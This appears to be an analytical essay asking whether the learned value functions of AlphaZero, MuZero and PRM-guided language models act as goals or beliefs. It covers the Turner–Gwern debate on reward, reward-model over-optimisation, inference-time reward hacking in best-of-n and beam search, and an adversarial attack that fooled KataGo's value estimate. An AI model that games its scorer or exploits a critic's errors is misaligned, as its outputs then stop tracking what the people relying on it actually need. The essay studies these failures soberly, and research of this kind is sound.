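Suppose a user tells a language-model agent, "Book a restaurant for four people on Friday." The agent also has a note predicting that the guests will enjoy the Italian restaurant most. The table compares the instruction and the note with two parts of a thermostat.

| Test | Set point | Thermometer reading | Instruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
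| Separable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read while choosing? | Yes | Yes | If the agent uses it | If the agent uses it |
| About outcomes? | Yes | No, about the present | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it alone changes what the system pursues? | Yes | Depends on the description | Yes, if the agent follows it | Depends on the description |
| Sets the standard of success? | Yes | No | Yes, for the task | No |

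The thermostat's set point passes all five tests, but that doesn't mean the thermostat wants a warm room. Mayr would call it only an analogue of a goal-directed organism, and an organisational theorist could say it has no goals of its own because it doesn't maintain itself. If the owner says 20°C is the wrong setting, the owner is judging the set point by their own goal of being comfortable.

If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the room will settle at 18°C, as if someone had lowered the set point by 2 degrees. Powers would say that the thermostat is still pursuing a reading of 20°C, but someone sitting in the room might say that it is now pursuing 18°C. The fourth test therefore doesn't clearly separate the thermometer from the set point. The fifth does, because only the thermometer's reading can be inaccurate.

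The instruction depends more on the system around it. Its text stays in the agent's input while the agent works, but the agent might ignore it. An experimenter could test this by changing "four" to "six" and seeing whether the booking changes. Even then, changing the words redirects the agent only if it already tends to follow instructions, much as Mayr's blueprint needs instructions for its use. If the user has miscounted the guests, the agent can carry out the instruction perfectly and still not meet the user's need. Other instructions fail the third test. For example, "Never use exclamation marks" is a rule about how to write and doesn't describe an outcome to bring about.

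Of the items that aren't goals, the prediction comes closest. It is separable and about an outcome, and an agent that relies on it will book a different restaurant if someone changes "Italian" to "Thai". Whether that changes what the agent pursues depends on whether its aim was to book the Italian restaurant or to please the guests. But the prediction is false if the guests dislike the food. A learned value is also a prediction about an outcome, so the fifth test will matter most for critics.

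## Is a learned value a goal, or a belief about how things will turn out?

A walker who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella when the forecast is for rain. The forecast changes what the walker does, but the wish to stay dry is separate from it. AlphaZero's learned value is a forecast of the game's result, and it changes which move the program plays, but it is less clear what in AlphaZero corresponds to the walker's wish.

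### Why a learned value looks like a belief

Training treats a value as a prediction. If AlphaZero loses from a position that its critic valued at 0.9, training lowers that value. Goals don't usually change this way. For example, a chess player who loses a game still wants to win as much as before.

A value can also be wrong. The critic predicts the average result of the program's own play, which may be far from perfect. Suppose the player to move would lose to a perfect opponent, but when AlphaZero plays both sides, the opponent finds the winning reply in only one game out of five. The player to move wins the other four, so the average result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a critic that returns 0.6 has predicted correctly.

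Values also measure how useful one thing is for getting another. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that researchers who study human decisions distinguish the instrumental expected value of an action from the intrinsic reward of an outcome. AlphaZero's values are instrumental. A position valued at 0.9 is worth reaching because it may lead to a win, and reaching it brings no reward if the program then loses the game.

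AlphaZero's search gives a less obvious reason to see a learned value as a belief, because it uses one critic for both players. The search favours moves with high values for the program on the program's own turns, and a minus sign in the search code makes it favour moves with low ones on the opponent's turns, so the same values are used to pursue opposite results.

### Why it looks like a goal

A goal determines which of two options is better. In an opening position, the end of the game is too far away for AlphaZero's search to use the official result, so the critic mostly determines which move is better. If the critic gives the highest value to a bad move, nothing else in the program could show that the move is bad.

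We would normally say that an investor who always buys the share an analyst rates highest wants to make money and believes the analyst. She can check her bank balance and find another analyst if the advice is poor. If she could never see her balance or change analysts, her purchases would follow the ratings whether or not they made money, and it would be harder to say that she was pursuing profit rather than highly rated shares. A trained MuZero playing chess is in much the same situation, because its parameters no longer change and its search never uses an official result.

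Suppose a critic overvalues positions in which the program has captured pieces. On the belief view, the program is trying to win but has a false belief about how to do it. On the goal view, it is trying to capture pieces. Both views predict the same captures until the search shows that a particular capture would lose the game. A program trying to win should then choose a different move.

### Direction of fit

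Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is at fault, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives a reason to change the world. According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, some philosophers have used this distinction to support David Hume's claim that no belief can motivate an action without a desire. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes Hume's view as fairly standard in the philosophy of mind.

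An online essay, also called *Direction of Fit*, gives the example of a robot that shakes hands. The robot has an expectation about the handshake, and one parameter controls how much it revises that expectation when it takes hold of someone's hand. At a low setting, the robot keeps its expectation and grips forcefully, so the expectation acts like a desire. At a high setting, it revises the expectation completely and its grip is limp, so the same expectation acts like a belief.

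AlphaZero's learning rate is a comparable setting, which controls how much each result changes the network. During training, the values change to fit the results. During a competition game, the learning rate is effectively zero, so no result can change the network. That alone doesn't make the values desires, because a printed tide table also stays the same when the tide comes in late, and it is still a prediction.

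For the value to be a desire, the program would also have to change the world to match it, and AlphaZero doesn't literally do this. Suppose the critic values the current position at −0.8. A program that tried to make the world match that number would play for a probable loss. AlphaZero instead looks for the move that leads to the highest value it can find, so −0.8 doesn't describe anything it is trying to bring about.

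A follower of Hume can therefore treat the critic's value estimates as AlphaZero's beliefs and the search's rule of preferring higher values as its desire. This fits the usual understanding of the field, and Junker lists reinforcement learning among the frameworks that distinguish beliefs from desires.

This division is flawed because the rule contains nothing about winning. If the critic predicted the length of the game instead, the same rule would make the program play for long games. A desire to win needs both the rule, which makes the program act on high numbers, and the critic, which determines what high numbers stand for.

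Some philosophers of mind don't expect beliefs and desires to be distinct. *Beyond desire* defends a version of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain works by predicting its own inputs, and argues that a single construct can play both roles. The distinction is also unclear in everyday experience. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* points out that people revise their views of their own values in response to evidence, for example when they get something they thought they wanted and find it disappointing.

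On balance, a value function by itself has only a belief's direction of fit, meaning that it is supposed to match the world. When it is part of a system that acts on it, it also has a goal's direction of fit, meaning that the system tries to make the world match it. How much it directs the system then depends on whether anything else in the system can overrule it.

### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

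Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward changes a network during training without becoming the trained network's goal. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that this argument neglects systems that plan, and the two debated the point using AlphaZero as an example.

Turner accepts that a system would aim at reward if its search judged outcomes mostly by the reward itself. He doesn't think AlphaZero is such a system. It learns an evaluator from the reward and then searches with that evaluator, so he thinks the program as a whole might aim at something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger.

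Gwern replies that the search corrects the evaluator. A long enough search builds the complete game tree and scores every ending with the true result, which removes the effect of any errors in the network's estimates. He regards the network as a cache, a store of earlier results that saves a program from repeating a calculation, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change which function it is.

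He also points out that Go and chess programs that use tree search are known for giving up territory or pieces when ahead, if doing so makes the win safer, and for taking large risks when behind. A program whose goal was to hold territory or pieces for their own sake would not play this way.

That evidence counts against the idea that AlphaZero aims to capture pieces, but its target could still be either the official result or a learned estimate of it. AlphaZero's critic learned from wins, draws and losses, so a program that only followed the critic would also give up pieces to make a win safer.

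The comparison with a cache is also loose. A cache returns exactly what the full calculation returned before, whereas AlphaZero's critic approximates the average result of the program's own games. In the earlier case, where the opponent finds the winning reply in one game out of five, a complete search would return −1 and a perfectly trained critic would return 0.6. Gwern also calls the network an amortisation of the search, which is closer, since each round of training makes the critic reflect better play, but training doesn't have to end in perfect play.

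Much of the disagreement arises because Gwern describes what AlphaZero's search would do with unlimited time, while Turner describes what produces its moves in the time it has.

### When more search corrects the critic

The core of Gwern's argument is sound. Suppose the complete game tree contains M unfinished positions. AlphaZero consults the critic on each one only when a simulation first reaches it, and later simulations continue past it. So out of N simulations, at most M end with a value from the critic. The rest end in finished games, where the rules determine the result. The critic's share of the evaluations is therefore at most M/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

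The search also has to combine the official results correctly. A position's true value, called its minimax value, is its result when both players choose their best moves. *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2012) sketches a proof that, in a finite tree, a search converges on the minimax values if it calculates each position's value from its best continuation. The proof covers any method of choosing branches that samples every ending without limit, provided that no two alternatives are exactly equal.

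AlphaZero averages its evaluations instead, so it also needs to concentrate its visits on good moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite a 2006 paper for their statement that this kind of search converges. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the 2006 proof incomplete. It relied on a kind of independence that doesn't hold in a tree, where the results from one position depend on what the search has already learned further down. They proved convergence for a modified search with a different exploration bonus. Their proof covers a single agent, not a two-player game, but they note that their bonus is closer to AlphaGo Zero's than the standard bonus is.

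For the official result to win out over the critic, then, three conditions have to hold:

- The search has exact rules, so that it simulates each move correctly and gets the true result at the end.
- The game is finite. If a line of play could go on forever, the search would always have to stop somewhere and ask the critic.
- There is enough search for every move to get repeated visits. This also requires every move to have a prior above zero, an assumption that *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* makes in its proofs.

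AlphaZero meets the conditions about rules and finite games, but "enough search" can be an enormous amount. Suppose k is 1, the best move's total stays near 0.5, and another move has a prior of 0.001 and a Q of zero. The search first tries this low-prior move after about 250,000 simulations, or about a minute at AlphaGo Zero's speed. Now suppose the move is good only because of a follow-up that also has a prior of 0.001, and the critic gives 0 to everything the search finds in between. The search needs to visit the low-prior move about 1,000 times before it tries the follow-up, which takes roughly 250 billion simulations, or two years at that speed.

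### A move that loses by force

Suppose a player must choose between moves A and B. The critic values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, but A lets the opponent force checkmate three moves later, while B lets the player force checkmate four moves later, counting each player's moves separately. For simplicity, the search tries every continuation up to a fixed depth and assumes that both players choose their best moves. The critic's values stay at 0.6 and 0.4 along the important lines until the game ends.

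The table compares a search that uses the exact rules with one that uses a learned model. The model has not learned either checkmate, so it gives these lines the same values as before.

| Moves searched, including A or B | A, exact rules | B, exact rules | Choice | A, learned model | B, learned model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
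| 4 | −1 | 0.4 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |

With exact rules, the choice changes at a depth of four, when the search reaches the checkmate after A. At that depth, the score for A comes from the rules, but the score for B still comes from the critic. At a depth of five, both scores come from the rules, and the critic no longer affects the choice.

AlphaZero's averages would change more gradually. If the search has made 70 visits to A with an average of 0.6, 11 losses would bring the average below 0.4. Even then, the program won't play B until B has more visits than A.

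The switch from A to B is good evidence that the 0.6 was a belief. The search drops the 0.6 when it gets better information about the result, even though the critic has not changed and would still return 0.6 for the position after A. If reaching highly valued positions were AlphaZero's goal in itself, finding that A loses would be no reason to avoid A.

With the learned model, the search keeps choosing A at every depth. Even if it converged perfectly, it would converge on the best move in the model's version of the game, where A is better. If the model had missed only the checkmate after A, the search would still prefer A at a depth of four. At a depth of five it would switch to B because B wins, but it would still have found nothing wrong with A.

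### What MuZero's model can correct

AlphaZero's rules do not depend on its training, so they can correct mistakes the critic has learned. MuZero learns its model and critic together from the same games, so both may be wrong about situations that were rare in those games.

He and colleagues tested search using MuZero's learned model, with random play in place of the critic. Without the learned policy prior, the search failed at landing a spacecraft and at Breakout, but had some success at balancing a pole. With the true rules of the pole task, the same search did much better and reached a higher final score. The learned model therefore limited how good the search could become, even with more simulations.

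They also tested how quickly extra search makes up for the lack of a good prior. With the true rules, the gap between searches with and without the learned prior shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew, but with the learned model it did not. Gwern's argument depends on the starting guesses mattering less as the search continues, and the learned prior, which is one of those guesses, kept mattering when the search used the learned model.

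In another experiment, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agent learned later. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, the early models made large errors about the later, better policies. If a model wrongly predicts that a good policy will do badly, searching the model for longer won't help the agent find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because that test covered only five steps.

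When He and colleagues restored the prior, search with the learned model improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than search with the true rules. It did not beat the policy in Breakout. They conclude that MuZero's model has a limited ability to improve the policy, and suggest that the model's main benefit may be to give the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

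The theorem by Shah and colleagues shows that even a perfect model leaves part of the critic's error in place if the search stops at a fixed depth. They bound the error in the search's average estimate by

γᴴ × ε + a term that shrinks as the number of simulations grows

where H is the depth and ε is the critic's largest error. More simulations remove only the second term. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, searching 10 steps ahead reduces the first term by just 3%, and halving it would take 231 steps. Without discounting, as in board games, looking further ahead doesn't reduce this term at all until the search reaches the end of the game.

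MuZero does better in board games. Guei and colleagues found that trained MuZero programs kept improving at small-board Go and Gomoku as they were given more simulations. In Pong, where the program already played almost perfectly, extra search made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in full-size Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's exact rules, even in searches up to 100 times longer than those in training.

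Guei and colleagues attribute the success in board games to averaging. In Go, the model's values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average over 15 or 30 imagined positions was more accurate than a single value. They show that search can still converge on the right move if the errors average out to zero. The errors don't average out in the example of moves A and B, because the model leaves out the checkmate every time and the average stays at 0.6.

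So more search doesn't guarantee that MuZero will correct its critic. In Go, more search often seems to correct it, but only because the model learned the game well. If the model had learned the game badly, the search could not detect that.

### Byrnes: the planner pursues what it has learned to want

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, places the goal in the learned values. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers agents that learn a model of the world, use it to predict rewards and values, and choose actions they predict will lead to high rewards. He assumes that the agent can't evaluate the true reward function on imagined situations, so it learns the reward for something only when that thing happens.

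Byrnes pictures such an agent as a planner with a little demon in its head. The planner acts on its desires, and the demon edits each desire to bring it closer to the reward that actually arrives. If the planner desires something by 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon makes the planner desire it less. Together they maximise reward, but the planner alone pursues whatever the demon has taught it to want. In a real agent, the desires are the learned values and predicted rewards, and the demon is the learning algorithm.

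Byrnes gives a reason why the planner might never come to want reward itself. A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and the desire for candy then predicts the reward accurately. Later, the child learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the demon has nothing to correct and does not attach a desire to the signals. Byrnes thinks a desire for reward could still develop in other ways, probably as one desire among many.

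MuZero fits Byrnes's assumption, and he mentions it as an example of the approach. AlphaZero fits the assumption only until its search reaches the end of a game, because the simulator then supplies the true result of the imagined line of play. Byrnes's argument is therefore weakest for searches that reach the end of a game, which is also the case where Gwern's argument is strongest.

Byrnes uses the word "desire" for everything that leads an agent to do one thing instead of another when both are possible. By that definition, MuZero's policy prior is a desire too, since it helps decide which moves the search examines. What he calls desires also change when the world fails to match them, which is how philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires. He gives a good account of what steers a planner, but he hasn't shown that it is a desire in the philosophers' sense.

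### Does AlphaZero want to win?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) think it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to something if that helps to predict its behaviour. On their account, AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position, though they do not locate this desire in any part of the program. From it, AlphaZero can derive smaller desires, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3.

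They call this desire unproductive, meaning it can direct behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. A program that wanted to win chess matches in general might try to persuade people to play against it, but AlphaZero never does. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad.

Direction of fit is central to Jebari and Lundborg's argument. Observation can confirm a belief or show that it is false, so an agent can acquire new beliefs by observing the world. It can't acquire desires that way, so they have to come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that AlphaZero could never turn itself into an agent with broad desires, however good at chess it became.

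If they are right that observation produces only beliefs, AlphaZero's learned value should be a belief, because the network learned it from the results of games. Richard Ngo challenges the premise by asking how an AI could acquire its first desire if every desire had to come from an earlier one. He thinks desires can arise either when an agent works out how to satisfy a desire it already has, or when something modifies the agent itself. A program that starts with random parameters and learns to play StarCraft begins with no desires and ends up wanting to win, because training has changed its parameters.

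de Font Reaulx raises a similar problem for the view that reward consists in satisfying learned goals, which Juechems and Summerfield defend. Learning a new goal seems to require a target for the learning to aim at, and providing a target was supposed to be the job of a goal.

Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is one of the outside influences they allow. Ngo replies that it is arbitrary whether we count the training algorithm as part of the agent or as something that acts on it. If the algorithm is part of the agent, an agent can acquire new desires from experience. If it is outside the agent, AlphaZero's critic came from an outside influence and could be a desire even on Jebari and Lundborg's account. Either way, the network's having learned a value from results doesn't prove that the value is a belief. We can tell more from what happens when a new result contradicts the value,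 as in the example of moves A and B.

Ngo also thinks that Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires too freely, and that their approach would give desires to rocks, though he regards this as mainly a dispute about words. Jebari and Lundborg also apply a stricter standard to some machines than to others. They say that a thermostat has no desire about the temperature of the room, only a desire to send a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. By that standard, AlphaZero might have only a desire to play the move its search visited most. They could reply that assuming AlphaZero is trying to win predicts its play well even in positions it has never encountered, whereas assuming a thermostat wants the room at a certain temperature fails when sunlight on the thermometer makes it cool a room that isn't warm.

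### AlphaZero, MuZero and a model guided by a PRM

AlphaZero's learned value is best described as a belief. It predicts a result that the rules define independently, and the search stops relying on it when the rules give a different answer. The official result, together with the rule of preferring higher values, is a stronger candidate for a goal. In an opening, as Turner points out, the learned value influences the move far more than the official result does. But the search relies on the prediction there because it can't yet see the result, and that reliance doesn't make the prediction a goal.

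MuZero's learned value was a belief during training, when real results kept correcting it. After training, a MuZero playing chess has nothing else to rank endings by, and its search can correct one learned value only with others. The value therefore functions as a goal. In Atari games, it shares this role with the predicted rewards, but MuZero has learned those too. The value still fails the last of the five tests in the previous section, because MuZero can give a position a value of 1 and then lose.

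Gwern's argument is even less useful for a language model guided by a PRM. When a user asks a new question, usually no branch of the tree of possible answers ends in an official result. Answers have a maximum length, so a search could in principle cover the whole tree, but a longer search brings the system closer to the highest-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is correct. AlphaProof is an exception, because Lean checks each finished proof.

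The scorer's training determines what its score is a belief about. KARL's score is a belief about success, whereas a score learned from human step labels is a belief about the latest step. A system that followed only step scores would choose ten valid steps that made no progress over a promising start with one mistake.

Unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, a PRM-guided model takes a question as input. The same scorer can guide the search for answers to thousands of different questions, and its score for the same text can change with the question. The best candidate for the goal is therefore the question, with the score as a belief about how well the text is answering it. This description holds only if the scores depend on the question in the right way. If the scorer gave high marks to long, confident answers whatever the question, the system would choose those answers, and no part of it would detect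 the mistake.

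## When the critic is wrong, what does the system pursue?

Choosing by a critic's score leads to different actions from choosing by the real outcome only when the critic is wrong. If a verifier gives its highest score to a wrong answer, best-of-n returns that answer, even if the pool contains seven right ones. Researchers have studied such mistakes closely because searching harder can make them more common. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

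### How selection finds the critic's mistakes

Suppose a right answer has a true score of 1 and a wrong one has a true score of 0, and the verifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. The table compares one right answer with a growing number of wrong ones.

| Wrong candidates | Average score of the best-scoring wrong one | Chance that the right answer scores highest |
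|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 66% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 12% |

The right answer's score averages 1 in every row, so it usually loses when it has 100 rivals. The verifier is as accurate on any single answer as it was before, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to include a large upward error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

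The example depends on there being only one right answer. A language model that keeps sampling usually produces more right answers along with the wrong ones. If one sample in 11 is right, 110 samples contain about ten right answers and 100 wrong ones. The best-scoring right answer then scores 1.77 on average and the best-scoring wrong one 1.25, so the extra sampling has helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes a similar point about quality that varies along a bell curve. If the noise is independent of quality and also follows a bell curve, higher-scoring answers are always better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. When quality and noise vary equally, average quality rises half as much as the score.

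Quality usually falls only when the critic makes a worse kind of mistake, such as badly overrating certain unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It learns to prefer length, and a hard enough search finds answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

Suppose 30% of a model's samples are right, and one in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier scores above every right one. The verifier makes no other mistakes.

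| Samples | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

This verifier would look almost perfect on a random batch of answers. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples still fails most of the time, because it will probably draw an answer that fools the verifier, and if it does, it always returns that answer.

### Rising scores and falling quality

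Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues saw this pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), one of the earliest studies of learned verifiers. They trained a verifier on a model's attempts at school mathematics problems, 100 per problem, each marked only by whether its final answer was right. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more candidate solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. The researchers suspected that the larger searches were finding solutions that fooled the verifier. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests.

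Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments, let those choose among n answers, and checked the chosen answers against the gold standard. The gold score rose and then fell as n grew, while the small models' own scores went on rising. The gold score closely followed the formula

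gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from the policy's ordinary answers, α is the early benefit of selecting, and β is the rate at which errors reduce that benefit. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 with about 150 samples and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

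Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A larger policy wrote better answers from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gold standard in these experiments is itself a model, so the experiments can't measure the further harm done where that model disagrees with people.

Later work has asked when the decline has to happen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

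shortfall ≤ C/N + √N × ε

where N is the number of samples, C is large if the policy rarely writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's ordinary output. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a bigger pool reaches rarer answers, on which the reward model may be much less accurate. With an ε of 0.02, the second term is 0.1 at 25 samples and 0.4 at 400. Huang and colleagues also proved that in some cases the shortfall really does grow this way. In their tests on the same kind of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell for several different policies.

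These are worst cases, and a decline isn't guaranteed. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the theorem is weaker than their description of reward hacking as "inevitable" suggests. Using a mathematical model of the same problem, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a best number of samples only when the judge's standards differ enough from the true ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that an incomplete verifier can accept more wrong answers as the number of samples grows.

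More training data for the critic postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of human comparisons the critic learned from and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of useful samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. In the theory behind this formula, a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises. Even so, the formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

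### Mistakes in the middle of an answer

A PRM that guides a search can cause errors earlier, by making the search discard a promising partial answer. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that beam search with a PRM beat best-of-n at small compute budgets but often did worse at large ones. On easy questions, more search could reduce accuracy. Some of the highest-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only a step or two long.

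*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) cites similar results from Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), who found that PRM-guided tree search could do worse than best-of-n because the step values were inaccurate. The gap widened in deeper searches and on unfamiliar problems. Wang and colleagues' value-guided search did better than voting alone, but it scored much longer blocks of text and so made far fewer decisions per answer.

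Joo and Klabjan's main theorem gives a minimum for how often such a search goes wrong. At each step, some of the possible continuations can still lead to the right answer and the rest are dead ends. If the search keeps only the highest-scoring one, then

chance of choosing a dead end ≥ Φ(c/σ)^G × [1 − Φ((Γ + c)/σ)^D]

G is the number of good continuations and D is the number of dead ends. σ is the size of the noise, Γ is the largest lead of any good continuation over a dead end before noise is added, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The cutoff c can be any number, so we choose the one that gives the highest minimum. The first factor is the probability that the noise lifts no good continuation above the cutoff, and the second is the probability that it lifts at least one dead end above it.

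The noise example fits this theorem, with G = 1, Γ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The minimum chance of failure is 16% with 10 dead ends, 45% with 100 and 74% with 1,000. The actual chances, from the first table, are 34%, 68% and 88%.

The risk then grows with the length of the answer. If every step has at least a 5% chance of ending in a dead end, a search of 20 steps stays on a good path at most 36% of the time. Joo and Klabjan assume that the scores get no noisier in later steps, so this growth comes only from facing the same risk repeatedly. Keeping several partial answers reduces the risk, because the search then fails only if all of them are dead ends, but it doesn't eliminate it.

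The theorem explains how a search can lose a good path, but it doesn't prove that more search has to make things worse. A policy that checks its work can recover from a bad step, as in the earlier draft that gave 17 × 4 as 58, so fewer steps are true dead ends than the theorem suggests. A larger pool normally contains more good continuations as well as more dead ends. If their proportions stay the same and the noise is independent, widening the pool helps, as it did with whole answers.

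### Selection rules that allow for error

If the critic can't be trusted completely, a system can choose less greedily. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n limits how much more likely the reward model can make any answer. It finds a threshold score λ and returns each answer with probability

the policy's own probability × (score − λ)/β

or never, if the score is below λ. The constant β sets how cautious the method is. Take the verifier that one answer in 1,000 can fool, and suppose it scores that answer 1, right answers 0.9 and other wrong answers 0. With a β of 0.1, λ comes out at about 0.57, and the system returns the misleading answer about 0.4% of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-n would eventually return it almost every time. Huang and colleagues proved that their method's guarantee holds as the number of samples grows.

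Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n but tune it with HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the point where quality peaks. HedgeTune needs true scores for some answers, so the correction depends on information from outside the critic.

Joo and Klabjan's rule, called maximin search, works on partial answers. It assumes that a PRM which overrates one partial answer probably overrates similar ones too. When it chooses which ones to keep, it maximises

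total score − B × √(total similarity)

where B is the assumed size of the errors and the similarities are summed over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Suppose the search can keep two of three partial answers. A scores 0.90, B scores 0.88 and C scores 0.80. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Ordinary beam search keeps A and B. With the error size set to 0.5, maximin search gives that pair 1.78 − 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.79 and gives A and C 1.70 − 0.5 × √2.2 = 0.96, so it keeps A and C. If the PRM was wrong about everything resembling A, the search still has C.

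If similar answers have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain, so the rule picks the set with the best guaranteed score. The rule needs no extra training. When true scores aren't available, the system estimates the error size from how much the PRM's scores vary within each solution, which is only a rough guide to how wrong the scores are.

Joo and Klabjan tried the rule with two small language models, one PRM and four mathematics benchmarks, using budgets of 16 and 64 partial answers. The rule was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and budget. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and then the average relative gain over ordinary PRM beam search on all four benchmarks, recalculated from the published accuracies.

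| Policy and budget | Best-of-n | PRM beam search | Maximin search | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 9% |

Joo and Klabjan report average gains of 17–35%, which is higher than their accuracies imply. Most of the gain also comes from two competition sets with only 30 questions each. On one of these, Phi's accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is little more than one extra question. On the two larger benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +4.4 points. The rule seems to help, but by less than the reported 17–35%.

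Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems without changing the policy. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. Both searches used the same corrupted scores, so how far a system follows a faulty critic depends partly on how its search uses the scores.

### A Go program that was sure it was winning

KataGo is a superhuman open-source Go program that searches much as AlphaZero does. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat one fixed version of it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games without playing good Go. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's value estimate gave it a high chance of winning until shortly before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

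Longer searches made the attack less effective, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo examined millions of positions per move. A strong amateur later learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. As with the losing move A in the previous section, the search could correct the critic only if it reached far enough ahead, and here the critic's error directed the search toward other moves.

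In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training KataGo on positions containing such rings, training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat the defended program.

### Pursuing a score, or pursuing the outcome by mistake

KataGo may have been pursuing a high value, which it had until the last moments, or it may have been trying to win and misjudged the position. Evidence that contradicts the value estimate can distinguish these explanations, as it did for move A. Within a game, once the search reaches the capture, KataGo's estimate drops sharply and it stops preferring the moves it had rated highly. This fits a program that had a false belief about who was winning.

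KataGo's parameters are fixed between games, so it can lose to the same trick a hundred times and still rate the ring just as highly in the next game. A person would have become suspicious after a few losses. KataGo's developers can retrain it, but then the developers are responding to the evidence, not KataGo.

Best-of-n responds to even less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, only the researchers saw the gold score, so nothing in the system could react when that score began to fall. Suppose a verifier prefers 398 to 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24. An experimenter could add a calculator's result to the prompt and have the verifier score the same two answers again. If it now preferred 408, its first score would look like a mistaken belief. If it still preferred 398, the system would return 398 even though the prompt contained the correct result. It would then be misleading to say that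 the system was trying to be correct, because no part of it would be using correctness to choose.

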